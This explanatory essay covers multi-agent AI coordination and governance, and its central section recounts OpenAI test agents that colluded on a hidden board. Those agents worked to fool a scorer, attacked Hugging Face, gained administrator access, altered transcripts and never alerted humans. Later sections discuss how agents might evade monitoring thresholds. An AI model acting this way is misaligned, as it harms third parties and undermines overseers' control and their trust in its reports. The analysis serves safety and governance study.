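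Whether agents coordinate in this way can depend on a routine line of instructions, so a developer could switch coordination on or off without noticing. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), agents with connected tasks shared a workspace, but nobody told them that other agents existed. One model used other agents' results in all 50 simulated worlds, but in only 1 of 50 when the researchers removed the instruction to check the workspace again before submitting.

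A protocol can also do part of a coordinator's job. The MIT Media Lab's *intelligence is in the interaction* describes agents that fished from a shared stock and drove it below 200. Under an ordinary messaging protocol, the stock stayed at 29. When the protocol also passed on signals about how others were adapting, the agents slowed down at about the same time, without having agreed to cooperate, and the stock recovered to 701. The protocol's designers had therefore done some of the coordinating in advance.

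Agents can also create a hierarchy that doesn't help them. The start-up investor Y Combinator and Olam Labs gave 50 GPT-6.1 Sol agents three hours to build a thriving civilisation in Minecraft. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* reports that zombies killed many of the agents on the first night, and that the agents then abandoned their more ambitious plans. Four agents spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" for one piece of fertiliser. ClawBeat's *50 AI agents tried to build a thriving Minecraft civilization* (2026) reports that the agents quickly formed hierarchies and asked permission for trivial actions, but never secured a lasting food supply.

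This was an informal demonstration, and no smaller or differently organised group attempted the same thing. In a separate strategy game, GPT agents that acted more like a hive beat a team of Claude agents with a single leader by six games to one. Because the teams used different models, we can't tell from the score which way of organising was better.

### What the hundredth agent adds

Many groups stop benefiting from new members long before they reach a hundred. In an experiment by NTT Research and Harvard, each agent saw a small piece of a country's flag, and the group had to identify the country. Adding agents helped at first because they contributed more pieces. Beyond about 16 agents, accuracy fell because competing interpretations made agreement harder, according to Under30CEO's *More AI Agents Won’t Necessarily Make Enterprise AI Smarter, Study Finds*. *When the Mythical Man-Month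 Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that groups building web applications were most efficient at about eight agents, when each agent used the fewest tokens, although total token use kept rising as the group grew.

Test results in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 suggest that large groups of agents mainly save time. Understanding AI reports that the biggest improvement came from going from one agent to 10. With a two-hour limit, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time.

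Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, has estimated how much faster a group gets. He uses an economic formula in which the speed of *N* workers, relative to one, is

*N*^λ

If λ is 1, twice as many workers finish in half the time. A lower λ means they increasingly get in each other's way, which is why economists call it the "stepping on toes" parameter. Ord puts it between 0.5 and 0.7 for groups of GPT-5.6 Sol agents, similar to estimates for people.

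| Agents | Speed if λ = 0.5 | Speed if λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 times | 5 times |
| 100 | 10 times | 25 times |
| 1,000 | 32 times | 126 times |
| 10,000 | 100 times | 631 times |

A hundred agents would therefore work 10 to 25 times as fast as one. A job that takes one agent 100 hours would take them 4 to 10 hours and use 400 to 1,000 hours of agent time in total. The hospitals might be willing to use that much agent time during an epidemic but not for an annual report.

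OpenAI used 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, but Noam Brown said he had no evidence that it took so many, and that 1,000 might have done nearly as well. OpenAI hadn't tested this because running thousands of agents is expensive. If Ord's range also applied to the model OpenAI used, 1,000 agents would have needed three to five times as long, or about 12 to 18 days instead of 88 hours.

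Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that adding agents increases speed much more than it increases the ability to solve harder problems, and that the gains on hard problems may stop altogether, though he acknowledges that the data are limited. The Microsoft and Berkeley team's one task that only a group could finish is evidence against this. Speed can also lead to greater ability indirectly if a large group of agents does AI research faster and so produces a better model sooner.

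It may be better to split a large group into competing teams than to enlarge one team. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) explains this by comparing typical results with lucky ones. Suppose there are 100 agents and scores vary according to a bell curve:

| How the agents work | Average score | Typical spread | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 alone | 50 | 10 | 75 |
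| 10 teams of 10 | 65 | 8 | 77 |
| 1 team of 100 | 70 | – | 70 |

The numbers are invented, but the study found the same pattern. The teams' advantage over lone agents grew with the budget. Each member of a team benefits from the others' work, and the separate teams still get ten chances at an unusually good result. However, the study tested teams of more than ten on only four tasks, with one to five runs for each size. The gain also depends on whether someone can recognise the best result, as with the thousand attempts at a proof.

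### Which jobs need a coordinator, and whether it can change

Agents perform better with a coordinator when they can work on parts separately but have to fit them into one result, such as a financial report or a large program. Equal agents can do at least as well without one when searching in different directions, and a single agent is often better when each step depends on the last. For example, each hospital's agent could forecast that hospital's admissions without a coordinator, but moving patients between hospitals during a surge would need one, because two agents might otherwise promise the same bed to different patients.

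Diminishing returns from adding agents also weaken the case for a single coordinator. If a team of ten agents gets most of the benefit of a larger one, a network can consist of many small teams, each with its own coordinator. These teams might share a directory or compete for the same job without a central planner directing them.

One agent can replace another as coordinator if it can read what the previous one knew. In *Instant Software Factories* (2026), a manager agent assigns tasks and adjusts the other agents' schedules, but its only memory between runs is on a shared board, so another agent could read the board and take over. Groups of computers already replace their leaders automatically. In Raft, a method that Diego Ongaro and John Ousterhout published in 2014, the leader regularly signals that it is still running. If the signals stop, another machine requests votes and becomes leader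 once a majority agrees. A group of five can keep working if any two fail. But Raft assumes that machines fail by stopping, not by sending false information, so agents with rival owners would need stronger safeguards.

Changing coordinators also takes time. If a new coordinator needs 20 minutes to read the board, changing daily wastes just over 1% of the time and changing hourly wastes a third. The loss is greatest on jobs like Cohere's, where the leader comes to understand the whole program before writing it, so it makes more sense to change coordinators between such jobs than during one.

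Rotating the coordinator keeps the group from depending on one agent, but the board still has to be kept somewhere. The software factory also has a merge gate, where review agents decide which changes to accept, and a stop switch that every agent checks before writing anything. Whoever controls that switch can stop the whole group, no matter which agent is coordinating that day.

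## What the agents that attacked Hugging Face formed

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had no appointed coordinator, but within days they had leaders, recruiters, rules and a division of labour. There are two main accounts of how this happened. One is by Wijk and colleagues, a team of two staff members from the research organisation METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, who investigated the agents' behaviour on site. The other, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), gives OpenAI's own findings.

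### A request for help

In OpenAI's hacking test, ExploitGym, each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and bring back a hidden code as proof. The company started tens of thousands of agents, each in its own closed environment. Some tasks were impossible, which the designers had not intended. OpenAI reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks that came up on the agents' message board were among those 198.

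The closed environments all used one internal service, where some agents noticed traces of others. Late on July 8, an agent that had decided its task was impossible used the service to post a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The first agent to post, which called itself PHASEONE10841, had started the messaging but apparently thought the others had discovered it for themselves.

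Agents had used similar boards since May. OpenAI wiped the previous one in early July while repairing the service, but agents were communicating again less than a day after the tests resumed. They could not have read the old messages. According to OpenAI's technical report, however, the internal research model behind most of the activity had gone through training while an earlier board existed, so it may have retained the habit of communicating this way.

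Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden code for any task without breaking into anything. But they believed that a scoring program would read the record of each agent's work and reject a code obtained by cheating. OpenAI ran no such check, so any agent with the code could have passed at once. Much of the agents' joint effort over the next few days, including the attack on Hugging Face, went into getting round the check they had imagined.

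The group could correct mistakes when its members had evidence. For example, the agents' virtual machines sometimes restarted, and an early theory was that the machines were short of memory. The agents dropped this theory after several reported restarts without a shortage. The belief about the scorer was harder to test, because an agent's run ended when it submitted its answer. After days of trying, the agents had learned little more than the beginning of the command that started the scoring program. About 95% of the agents ran on the same model, and they relied on the same published paper about the test, so it is not surprising that they shared the mistake.

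### Assignments, rules and conflicts

About ten hours after the board opened, an agent arrived that had the same task as the founder but a much larger computing budget. The founder sent it a file of notes, and this successor became a coordinator, sending hundreds of assignments to other agents. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it issued about 10% of all assignments during its active periods, with its share falling from about 20% at the start to about 5% by July 11.

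Agents that accepted an assignment often passed parts of it on to others. Of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had received work that originated with the successor. The sample is small, so the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%. The successor therefore had wide influence, but other agents issued most of the assignments, and many agents had been working on the same projects before the successor took them up.

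The agents also invented rules for working together. They used "HOLD" to ask others to wait and "VETO" to block a proposal, and an "owner" was responsible for a shared resource. In one team, only agent B was supposed to change a shared file. The file disappeared and B did not respond. Agent D considered whether breaking the rule would be worse than leaving the file missing, and looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar case. It then announced a countdown and replaced the file when nobody objected, and B later thanked it.

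The rules often failed because agents had no reliable way to enforce them. One agent announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it. Another posted a HOLD but found that somebody had changed its files anyway. OpenAI quotes a complaint about an agent that blocked a shared queue with constant updates and ignored requests to pause. But the other agents did hold when the one that led much of the attack asked them to wait while it prepared its next step.

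Useful conventions spread from agent to agent. The first personal mailbox appeared on July 9, but nobody ever wrote to it. Another agent had the same idea on July 10, apparently independently, and others began copying it later that day. On July 13, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, agents began adding digital signatures to prove who had written each message. By the end of that day, 19 agents had signed 429 messages, although at least one agent acted on a signed order without checking the signature.

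### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some experiments could only succeed if an agent risked failing its own task. The successor assigned long-running agents as recruiters. They looked for agents whose budgets had nearly run out and pressed them to volunteer.

One agent promised to take part because it thought it should obey the collective, then tried to delay for two hours. Another agent told it that its score was already lost, while the result would save hundreds of others, and it appears to have gone ahead. A different agent still had a very large budget and worried that taking part would forfeit its chance of passing. Others urged it to go on, and it decided that the sacrifice was rational because its prospects might already be close to zero.

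According to Mother Jones, Andrew Hall, a researcher at Anthropic, found this willingness to make a "rational sacrifice" for the greater good one of the most striking parts of the investigation. But many of the volunteers thought they had little to lose by helping others. Agents that had seen the hidden code illegitimately called themselves "poisoned" because they expected the scorer to disqualify them whatever they did next.

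Agents that still expected to pass are therefore a better test of loyalty to the group. The agent that had first proposed one of these experiments prepared to run a version on itself. It then estimated that the risk to its own task outweighed the likely benefit and removed the experiment minutes before submitting its answer.

Self-interest does not fully explain the agents' behaviour. Agents often posted discoveries that did nothing for their own tasks, and some spent their remaining budget helping others. Wijk and colleagues did not notice agents free-riding, or using others' work without contributing their own effort, and found only a few explicit trades of help for help. Agents that cared only about their own scores would probably have done more of both.

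### Joining the attack

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the effort to understand the scorer. Agents hoped the company's private datasets would contain records of earlier tests. On July 11, one agent found a way to get data out of Hugging Face's systems, and hundreds of others left their projects to join. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined, although some may have taken part only briefly. About 700 agents joined in total.

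Wijk and colleagues used AI agents to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined in the busiest period. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
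| Restarting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

Nearly all of these agents had a reason connected with the test. Only a quarter mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and about a fifth mentioned helping others. This suggests that most did not join on orders or out of devotion to the group. But the investigators did not have time to check the classifications closely, and an agent's written reasoning may leave out some of what influenced it.

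The high proportion of agents that joined the attack is also weaker evidence of unity than it appears, because most of the agents were copies of one model and could see what the others were doing. One agent recognised that the attack went beyond its task, but continued because the task was impossible and its peers were taking part.

At least one agent judged that another agent's activity was malicious and refused to join in. Another kept using stolen login details but chose not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. In a third case, an agent wanted to email a dataset's owner to ask for access, and first asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the plan because it considered the email social engineering, which means manipulating people to get into a system. The first agent obeyed, although the agent that vetoed the plan had probably joined the attack itself.

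Such objections rarely changed what the agents did. In about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, the investigators found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them tried to.

### Why activity fell

At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same time. All eleven coordinators identified in the investigation as the attack's most important had stopped by early that day. Activity on the board then fell sharply.

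One explanation is that the group could not function without its leaders. But it had also lost many ordinary members, and the attack had produced little that helped the agents fool the scorer. The founder's successor had sent agents to look for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and the software used in the test. They found none, and the successor seems to have lost interest. All this happened within about a day, so we can't tell from the timing how much each cause mattered. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended the runs, but do not know what it was. Activity was already low when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13.

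The group seems to have been able to replace its coordinators. On July 13 the remaining agents turned back to OpenAI's own systems, and a new agent was among those directing the work. Agents that arrived later found the board and began signing their messages as the earlier agents had. They did not have to start again because the board still held files and conventions from agents that were no longer running.

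### Who controlled the group

None of the agents was a centre of control. The agent that started the board did not run it, and its successor was not the main coordinator of the attack. Other agents took on that role on July 11, including the one that had gained deeper access to Hugging Face's systems. An agent could gain influence by making a discovery or having time to organise others, but it could not make them obey.

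OpenAI had the power to stop the agents but did not use it for days. On June 27, before the July attack, a security tool flagged unusual activity, and staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board. According to OpenAI, the staff advised that the test could continue. After the attack, the company did not detect suspicious activity until July 19, when it began to stop the runs. By then, agents had gained administrator access to part of the system that ran their virtual machines. This access could in time have weakened OpenAI's control.

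On the grid of purpose and control, the group therefore belongs in the column with a centre of control, but that centre was outside the group and largely unaware of what it was doing. Among the agents, control was spread widely but unevenly.

The agents' unity of purpose is harder to classify. As a group, they were somewhere between a market of separate agents and a colony with one aim. Each agent had its own test to pass, and for a few days most of them tried to pass the same way, by fooling the scorer. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and looked for access and tools that might be useful to the collective.

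### Hive mind, tribe, society or shared incentive

Observers have proposed several descriptions of what the agents formed.

| Description | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Hive mind | Agents took risks for the group, and nearly all joined the attack | Agents ignored orders, fought over files and often put their own tests first |
| Tribe | They copied conventions, followed precedent and checked identities | They formed the group within days, mostly in pursuit of similar aims |
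| Small society | They had a hierarchy, rules and a division of labour | Little, because the description fits so many kinds of group |
| Similar models with the same incentive | About 95% ran on one model, and most faced tasks that no model had solved | They gave help without asking for any in return |

Speaking to CBS News, David Scott Krueger compared the agents to prisoners who cooperate once somebody removes their handcuffs. This fits the evidence better than his comparison with a bee colony, which implies that the agents put the group before themselves. Prisoners can plan an escape together while each wants his own freedom. OpenAI likewise concluded that the swarm was "not a perfectly coherent intelligence".

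Morris argues that the agents formed a tribe by repeating the stages through which human cultures developed. In his account, people first imitated their peers, which produced norms. They then emulated prestigious members and made sacrifices for shared ideals, and finally created institutions to preserve their traditions. The mailboxes are consistent with imitation, and agent D's use of precedent resembles respect for custom.

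His evidence is weaker where he compares the agents' tampering with records to how human communities manage their reputations. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' stated reason was to fool an automatic scorer. The stages also overlapped: agents made sacrifices on the second day and were still inventing conventions on the fifth.

David Rein, a METR employee who did not work on the investigation, said OpenAI had "a complex mini-society of AIs living in its infrastructure", according to Mother Jones. The phrase describes the agents' organisation well, but it doesn't help predict what they would have done if their circumstances had changed, because societies can have many different aims.

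A shared incentive explains why agents with impossible tasks gathered on the board, why they worked on cheats that would suit everyone, and why they moved to Hugging Face when it seemed to offer information about the scorer. It does not fully explain their generosity, which could come from OpenAI's training for cooperation. OpenAI believes this training led to the unauthorised communication.

The tests of collective agency do not settle whether the agents formed a collective agent. Small teams had procedures for reaching joint decisions, such as vetoes and countdowns, but the whole group had none, so it does not clearly meet List and Pettit's standard for a group with views of its own. Nobody has applied the formal causal test to the incident. The agents moved to Hugging Face suddenly, as a single actor trying to fool the scorer might have done, but hundreds of similar agents with the same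 aim would have done the same on hearing the same news.

A better experiment would have been to tell the agents that the scorer checked only the hidden code. If each agent cared mainly about its own test, most of those with the code would have submitted it and left. If they had formed an actor with a lasting aim of gaining access and power, many would have stayed to continue the attack.

On the present evidence, the agents formed a loose coalition of near-copies. In some joint projects they came close to acting as a collective agent, but they were not a hive mind.

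### How reliable the evidence is

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Their initial transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity, but OpenAI later supplied many more. The investigators could link 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in the enlarged collection, so large gaps in the record of the main board are unlikely. They did not examine events after July 13 or how the behaviour had arisen in training.

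OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' report. It also limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so they had to paraphrase the rest. The investigators say that, except where they note otherwise, the company removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI. They stand by the report's claims but acknowledge that they made some decisions about it partly because they were concerned about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders. OpenAI's own account drew partly on their work, so the two reports are not independent.

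The investigators' reliance on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts is a more direct problem for judging how unified the agents were. That model had powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. It made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, and the investigators warn that it may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated those agents were. The investigators found no sign that it had lied, but could not rule this out. They also could not question the internal model behind most of the activity, because OpenAI had withdrawn it.

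Agents had also altered entries in about 7% of the transcripts, so those entries did not match what the agents had done. All the alterations the investigators found were small tests and easy to recognise. They saw no sign of more skilful ones, but could have missed them.

### Agents on a public wiki

A second group of agents used a little-visited German-language wiki and left a public record there that anyone can study without OpenAI's permission. The collusion.wiki researchers found about 18,000 posts under more than 3,700 names that agents had given themselves. Most of the activity was in June 2026. The researchers have strong but indirect evidence that these were internal OpenAI agents, including the agents' own statements and the network addresses they used. They believe this group was distinct from the one that attacked Hugging Face.

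These agents had to answer timed questions by looking things up on the web, which they were supposed to be able to read but not write to. Many received questions that other agents had already answered, so they could gain a great deal by sharing. They asked for answers, pooled results and exchanged ways around their restrictions. When the administrator of a wiki they were using began deleting their pages in alphabetical order, one agent made a backup whose name began with "ZZZ" so that it would last longer.

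The wiki supports the idea that similar agents will start cooperating when they face the same difficulty and find a place to leave messages. It is weaker evidence of what they wanted, because the public record contains their posts but not their private reasoning. It also isn't a fully separate test, since both groups apparently came from the same company and may have learned similar habits in training. Visitors from OpenAI's network addresses started viewing the pages on June 21, and the agents almost entirely stopped posting the next day.

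## Whether a network without a centre can be governed

OpenAI could stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face because they all ran on its computers. If a thousand owners had run them, each could have stopped only a few. Some writers see the lack of a centre as the danger, because nobody can step in when the network does harm.

### Boats that heed the warning

*When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) describes a hundred fishing boats leaving harbour. A voice on the radio tells them to turn back because somebody has sighted whales. Ninety captains turn back, some because they care about whales and others because they fear a fine. The other ten carry on and come home with a catch, which gives the captains who obeyed less reason to do so next time. AI agents will soon face the same choice, but without a harbourmaster, fines or reputations to make the others comply.

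Even a small advantage can make a behaviour common if the advantage lasts. Suppose the boats that ignore warnings earn 10% more each season, and their numbers grow 10% faster than those of the careful boats. If they started as 10% of the fleet, they would make up half of it after about 23 seasons, even if no captain changed his mind about whales. Companies could replace their AI agents every week, in which case the same shift would take less than six months.

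Bariach and Law use the term "unruly swarms" for populations of agents whose joint behaviour would remain unpredictable even if each agent were made safe separately. One reason is that any open network will contain some agents that don't follow human values, a few of them by design. The essay compares this to the state of nature described by the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, in which people live in distrust because no common power restrains them. His solution was for people to give up some of their freedom to a sovereign, not to make each person better. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) denies that such a network is a society, because its definition of a society requires shared rules and a way to settle disputes.

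The agents in the July incident had rules but no central authority, and they could not reliably enforce those rules. Current law may not fill this gap. Social Europe points out that the European Union's AI Act evaluates individual models, much as regulators before the financial crisis examined individual banks and overlooked the system that connected them.

### Harm without a culprit

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch imagines how such a network could destroy humanity without anyone intending it. Companies buy software to help their managers, and later let it replace the managers. The companies that automate fastest make deals fastest, so the rest have to follow. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another and form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. They sell people plenty of cheap goods,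 so nobody can show in court that they do harm. By the time people realise that the companies are working against humanity's long-term interests, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies then use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need but machines don't.

Critch tells three versions of the story. In one, companies automate management first, and in another they start with engineering. In the third, governments demand detailed reports from companies, but countries with looser rules attract the business, and the stricter ones relax their rules or fall behind. All three versions end the same way because competition drives each of them. He compares this to a group of people walking to a restaurant, who will keep heading there even if one of them wanders off or someone else takes the lead. Making one company's AI safe, or shutting it down, might likewise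 achieve little if another company took its place.

The story in which AI systems working for a company's owners let those owners run out of water is more plausible if each board gives up control in small steps. A board might review its AI's decisions every day, then every month, then hardly ever, because its rivals move faster without reviews. Every board might wish that they would all slow down, but any board that did so alone would fall behind. On the other hand, keeping people alive would cost a rich automated economy very little, so a company that set aside part of its output for this would hardly fall behind. AI systems that can run whole industries should also be good at negotiating a deal to slow down. Much therefore depends on whether companies and countries could hold one another to such a deal.

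Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a quieter process in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Institutions have served people partly because companies needed workers and customers, and states needed taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over this work, institutions have less reason to serve people, even if nobody seizes power. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from automated companies could more easily ignore its voters than one that taxes their wages. A leader who stages a coup with AI no longer needs other people's cooperation, and the same could become true of institutions in general. Social Europe adds that decisions to hand tasks to agents can each be sensible but together leave people with formal authority and little actual control.

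These accounts explain how such harm could happen, but don't measure how likely it is. They also don't show that the remedy must be a single ruler. The fishing boats need someone to enforce the warning, but several people at the harbour can share that job.

### Why an enforcer tends to become a centre

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, give a simple condition for when a penalty deters an agent that cares only about profit:

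*pS* ≥ *G*

Here *G* is what the agent gains by breaking a rule, *p* is the probability that somebody catches and punishes it, and *S* is what it loses if punished. If an agent gains £500 by booking beds it doesn't need and has a 10% chance of being punished, the penalty has to be at least £5,000.

Both ways of strengthening deterrence give power to the enforcer. Raising *p* means letting it see more of what agents do, and raising *S* means letting it take more of their money or stop them from working. A party that could see nearly everything and stop nearly anyone would be a centre of control. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their proposals need some central enforcement. If powerful people, or a network that had become generally intelligent, captured that enforcement, they could switch off the safeguards or use them as weapons.

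A penalty also works only if the agent has something to lose. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents deposit a bond before taking on high-stakes tasks, and forfeit it if an independent AI overseer finds that they acted maliciously or negligently. This would solve the problem of agents that can't pay a fine, but large companies could more easily tie up £5,000 for each agent than small ones.

### Six safeguards and whom they empower

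*Distributional AGI Safety* combines many safeguards in the hope that they will not all fail for the same reason. Six are directly relevant to whether a network can stay plural.

Giving agents identities would make owners answerable for them. Each agent would have an unforgeable identifier, which a central directory would link to a person or company with a verified legal identity. The link would extend to any agents that the agent created. The network would lose little collective intelligence, apart from the contributions of people who wanted to stay anonymous. But the directory's operator could shut an agent out of the market by revoking its identifier. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* also predicts agents with no owner to register. They would pay for their own computing and move their parameters between providers, which the OpenAI agents never tried, so there would be no single place to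 switch them off.

Naming the owners doesn't settle who is responsible when many agents cause a harm together. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the law could treat a group of agents like a company, which is liable as a single entity, so that victims would have somebody to sue. However, an owner who might have to pay for other owners' mistakes would want a say in how those owners' agents behaved, so shared liability could push a plural network towards common management.

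Separated sub-markets address the danger that a network suddenly becomes much more capable as its members combine their skills. An agent that runs code could contact one that holds data only through a slow, monitored gateway, whose operator could delay or refuse any request. Of the six safeguards, this one probably reduces collective intelligence the most, because the purpose of a network is to combine different skills. If the four agents that wrote a financial report had to pass 30 requests through a gateway, and each request took a minute, a job of a few minutes would take over half an hour.

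Circuit breakers slow or halt trading when activity rises too fast, to prevent a chain of failures. They might react to a jump in transactions, a group that takes an unusual share of resources, or a burst of new tools. Their responses could range from higher fees for a few agents to a pause of nearly all activity. Circuit breakers give power to whoever sets the triggers and decides when trading may resume. Stock exchanges have used them for decades, not always successfully. China's exchanges dropped their circuit breaker in January 2016 after a few days. It had ended trading early twice and seemed to make investors rush to sell before the next halt.

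Under a capability cap, the market would isolate a group and limit its computing power if the group showed signs of improving dangerously quickly. For example, its members might create new agents at a growing rate or suddenly do much better on standard tests. The most successful groups would be the most likely to trigger the cap, since a group that had found a better way to design medicines would look much like one getting out of control. The people who choose the tests would in effect decide which kinds of progress may continue.

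Tomašev and colleagues also want to detect "intelligence cores", clusters of agents with stable, dense links that may be turning into a single powerful system. Monitors would map who deals with whom and look for clusters that also gain resources and solve harder problems. Monitoring doesn't slow the network, but it gives the monitors detailed knowledge of everyone's dealings, so companies with secrets may prefer to stay outside. The method could also miss copies of an agent that act alike without exchanging messages. Agents that their owners delete, copy and restart are also hard to track.

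Taxes on accumulated power would keep any one group from growing too powerful for the others to restrain. Tomašev and colleagues mention this tax but give no rate or way to calculate it. Suppose a market taxed any group that held more than 5% of the market's computing power. A group with 8% could split into two groups of 4% and pay nothing, unless the tax collector knew that they had the same owner. The tax therefore depends on the directory of identities and gives power to the same central bodies. It could also discourage large teams on jobs where size helps.

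Taxing particular kinds of behaviour is easier. One proposal is a fee for adding information to a shared database, which rises with how much of the information is already there. An agent whose contribution was 95% redundant would pay a lot, because redundant material makes searching slower and less accurate for everyone. But redundancy can be useful, for example when two hospitals independently report the same outbreak. Another proposal is a tiny charge on every interaction, to discourage agents from flooding others with offers.

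### A cluster that exceeds its share

Suppose a flu surge begins while the hundred hospitals are trading beds, staff and forecasts with other organisations through one market of 1,000 agents. Twelve agents specialise in finding beds, and they need 20 messages to place one patient. A circuit breaker slows any cluster that sends more than 20% of the messages and limits it to about 10% until a person has reviewed the case.

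| | Normal hour | Surge | After slowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages from the cluster | 800 | 2,800 | 1,020 |
| Messages from everyone else | 9,200 | 9,200 | 9,200 |
| Cluster's share | 8% | 23% | 10% |
| Patients placed per hour | 40 | 140 | 51 |

If the review takes three hours, 267 patients wait longer for a bed. But if the cluster was buying up spare beds to resell them at a higher price, the same rule has prevented a shortage. The breaker reacts to the amount of traffic, which is the same in both cases.

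A cluster that knew the rule could send 2,290 messages an hour, staying just under 20%, and still book 114 beds. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to evade thresholds in this way, and recommend that overseers change the thresholds and keep them secret, as auditors do with some of their checks. Secret thresholds are harder to evade but also harder to challenge. If the breaker slowed one supplier's agents and spared a rival's, the supplier could not easily tell whether the overseer had applied a rule or favoured the rival.

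### Splitting the power to enforce

One way out of the dilemma is to divide the powers an enforcer needs so that nobody holds them all. Ruan argues that agents should not plan a task, carry it out and judge the result themselves, and proposes separating these powers as a constitution separates parliament, government and courts. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) develops the idea for agents with different owners. Agents propose and vote on working rules, such as budgets and deadlines, which become smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that carry out an agreement automatically. People judge disputes, and penalties fall on the human owner of the agent at fault. The agents decide what work gets done but can't change the standards by which others judge them.

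Some power remains concentrated. A human panel can freeze all of an owner's agents and amend the constitution, although it can't write the working rules or run tasks. If a centre of control is whoever could stop most of the network, this panel is one, though its power is more limited than that of a company that owns every agent. The design also relies on a few administrative agents that everyone has to trust. Ruan and Zhang concede that the design has no defence if the human judges are corrupt and most of the agents are hostile.

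Copies of one model create a further problem for this design. To catch agents that secretly vote as a bloc, the software looks for agents that rank the options in nearly the same order. A hundred copies might do so without colluding, because they share the same habits. The software would then either flag innocent agents or have to allow so much similarity that it could miss real conspirators.

A network can also give the same enforcement job to several bodies. Tomašev and colleagues recommend several independent overseers with the authority to investigate and intervene. How well this works depends on how many of them have to agree. Suppose there are five overseers. In a given year, each has a 2% chance of wanting to halt the network for an improper reason, such as a bribe, and a 20% chance of overlooking a real danger.

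| Overseers needed for a halt | Chance of an improper halt | Chance of missing a real danger |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 9.6% | 0.03% |
| Any three | 0.008% | 5.8% |
| All five | Almost zero | 67% |

A sensible compromise would let any one overseer slow a few agents for an hour, but require three of the five to halt the whole network. However, the figures assume that the overseers' mistakes are independent. If all five used copies of one model to read the network's records, they might all miss the same danger, and the chance of missing it would be about 20% under every rule.

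### Overlapping authorities, contracts and competition law

The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that manage shared fisheries, pastures and irrigation canals without a single owner or ruler. She favoured "polycentric" governance, in which many authorities with overlapping areas make rules for local conditions. Ruan and Zhang report that in her experiments, groups that shared a resource achieved 37% of the possible benefit when they could not communicate, and 97% to 100% when they could communicate repeatedly and had chosen their own penalties. People were also more likely to obey rules they had made than identical rules imposed by others.

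Each city might set its own rules for booking hospital beds, and a regional body might handle transfers between cities. If a supplier gained control of one city's authority, the regional body could still act, and neither could stop every agent in the country. But coordination would be slower. Two authorities may give contradictory orders during a surge, and companies may move their agents to the most lenient city, as they move to the most lenient country in Critch's third story.

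*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes governing agents through legally enforceable contracts, an existing institution that doesn't require the agents to be benevolent. Different courts could hear different disputes, so no court would need the power to shut down the whole network. But a contract protects mainly the people who sign it. In the production web, every deal could satisfy both parties while harming everyone else.

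Competition law limits how much power one company can gather. Authorities can block mergers, punish abuses by dominant companies and sometimes break them up. They could, for example, stop a supplier of hospital agents from buying the directory where its rivals advertise. They can do this without controlling the agents, but their cases often take years, and agents can corner a market in an afternoon. Critch adds that authorities that judge companies by their effect on consumers would find little to object to in a production web that sells cheap goods. Competition law might even forbid rival companies from agreeing to slow down.

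Cartels of agents are also hard to prosecute, because a cartel case usually needs evidence that companies reached an understanding. Agents that match each other's public prices may leave no such evidence. Researchers have tried a simulation in which penalties depend on the state of the market, regardless of what the agents said to one another.

### Agents that faced real penalties

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues placed two AI-run companies in a simulated market with two goods. In each round, the companies decided how much of each good to produce, and the more they produced in total, the lower the price. They could not talk to each other. In an earlier study by Lin and colleagues, companies in this position had quickly learned to divide the market, with each dominating one good.

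Suppose two companies can each make goods A and B, and each good sells for 100 minus half its total output. The first company can make a unit of A for 40 and a unit of B for 50, while the second can make A for 50 and B for 40. If they compete in both goods, each company earns about 1,444 per round. If each makes only its cheaper good and limits output to 60 units, the price of each good rises from about 63 to 70 and each company earns 1,800. The temptation to divide the market, *G* in the condition for deterrence, is therefore a gain of about 356 per round for each company.

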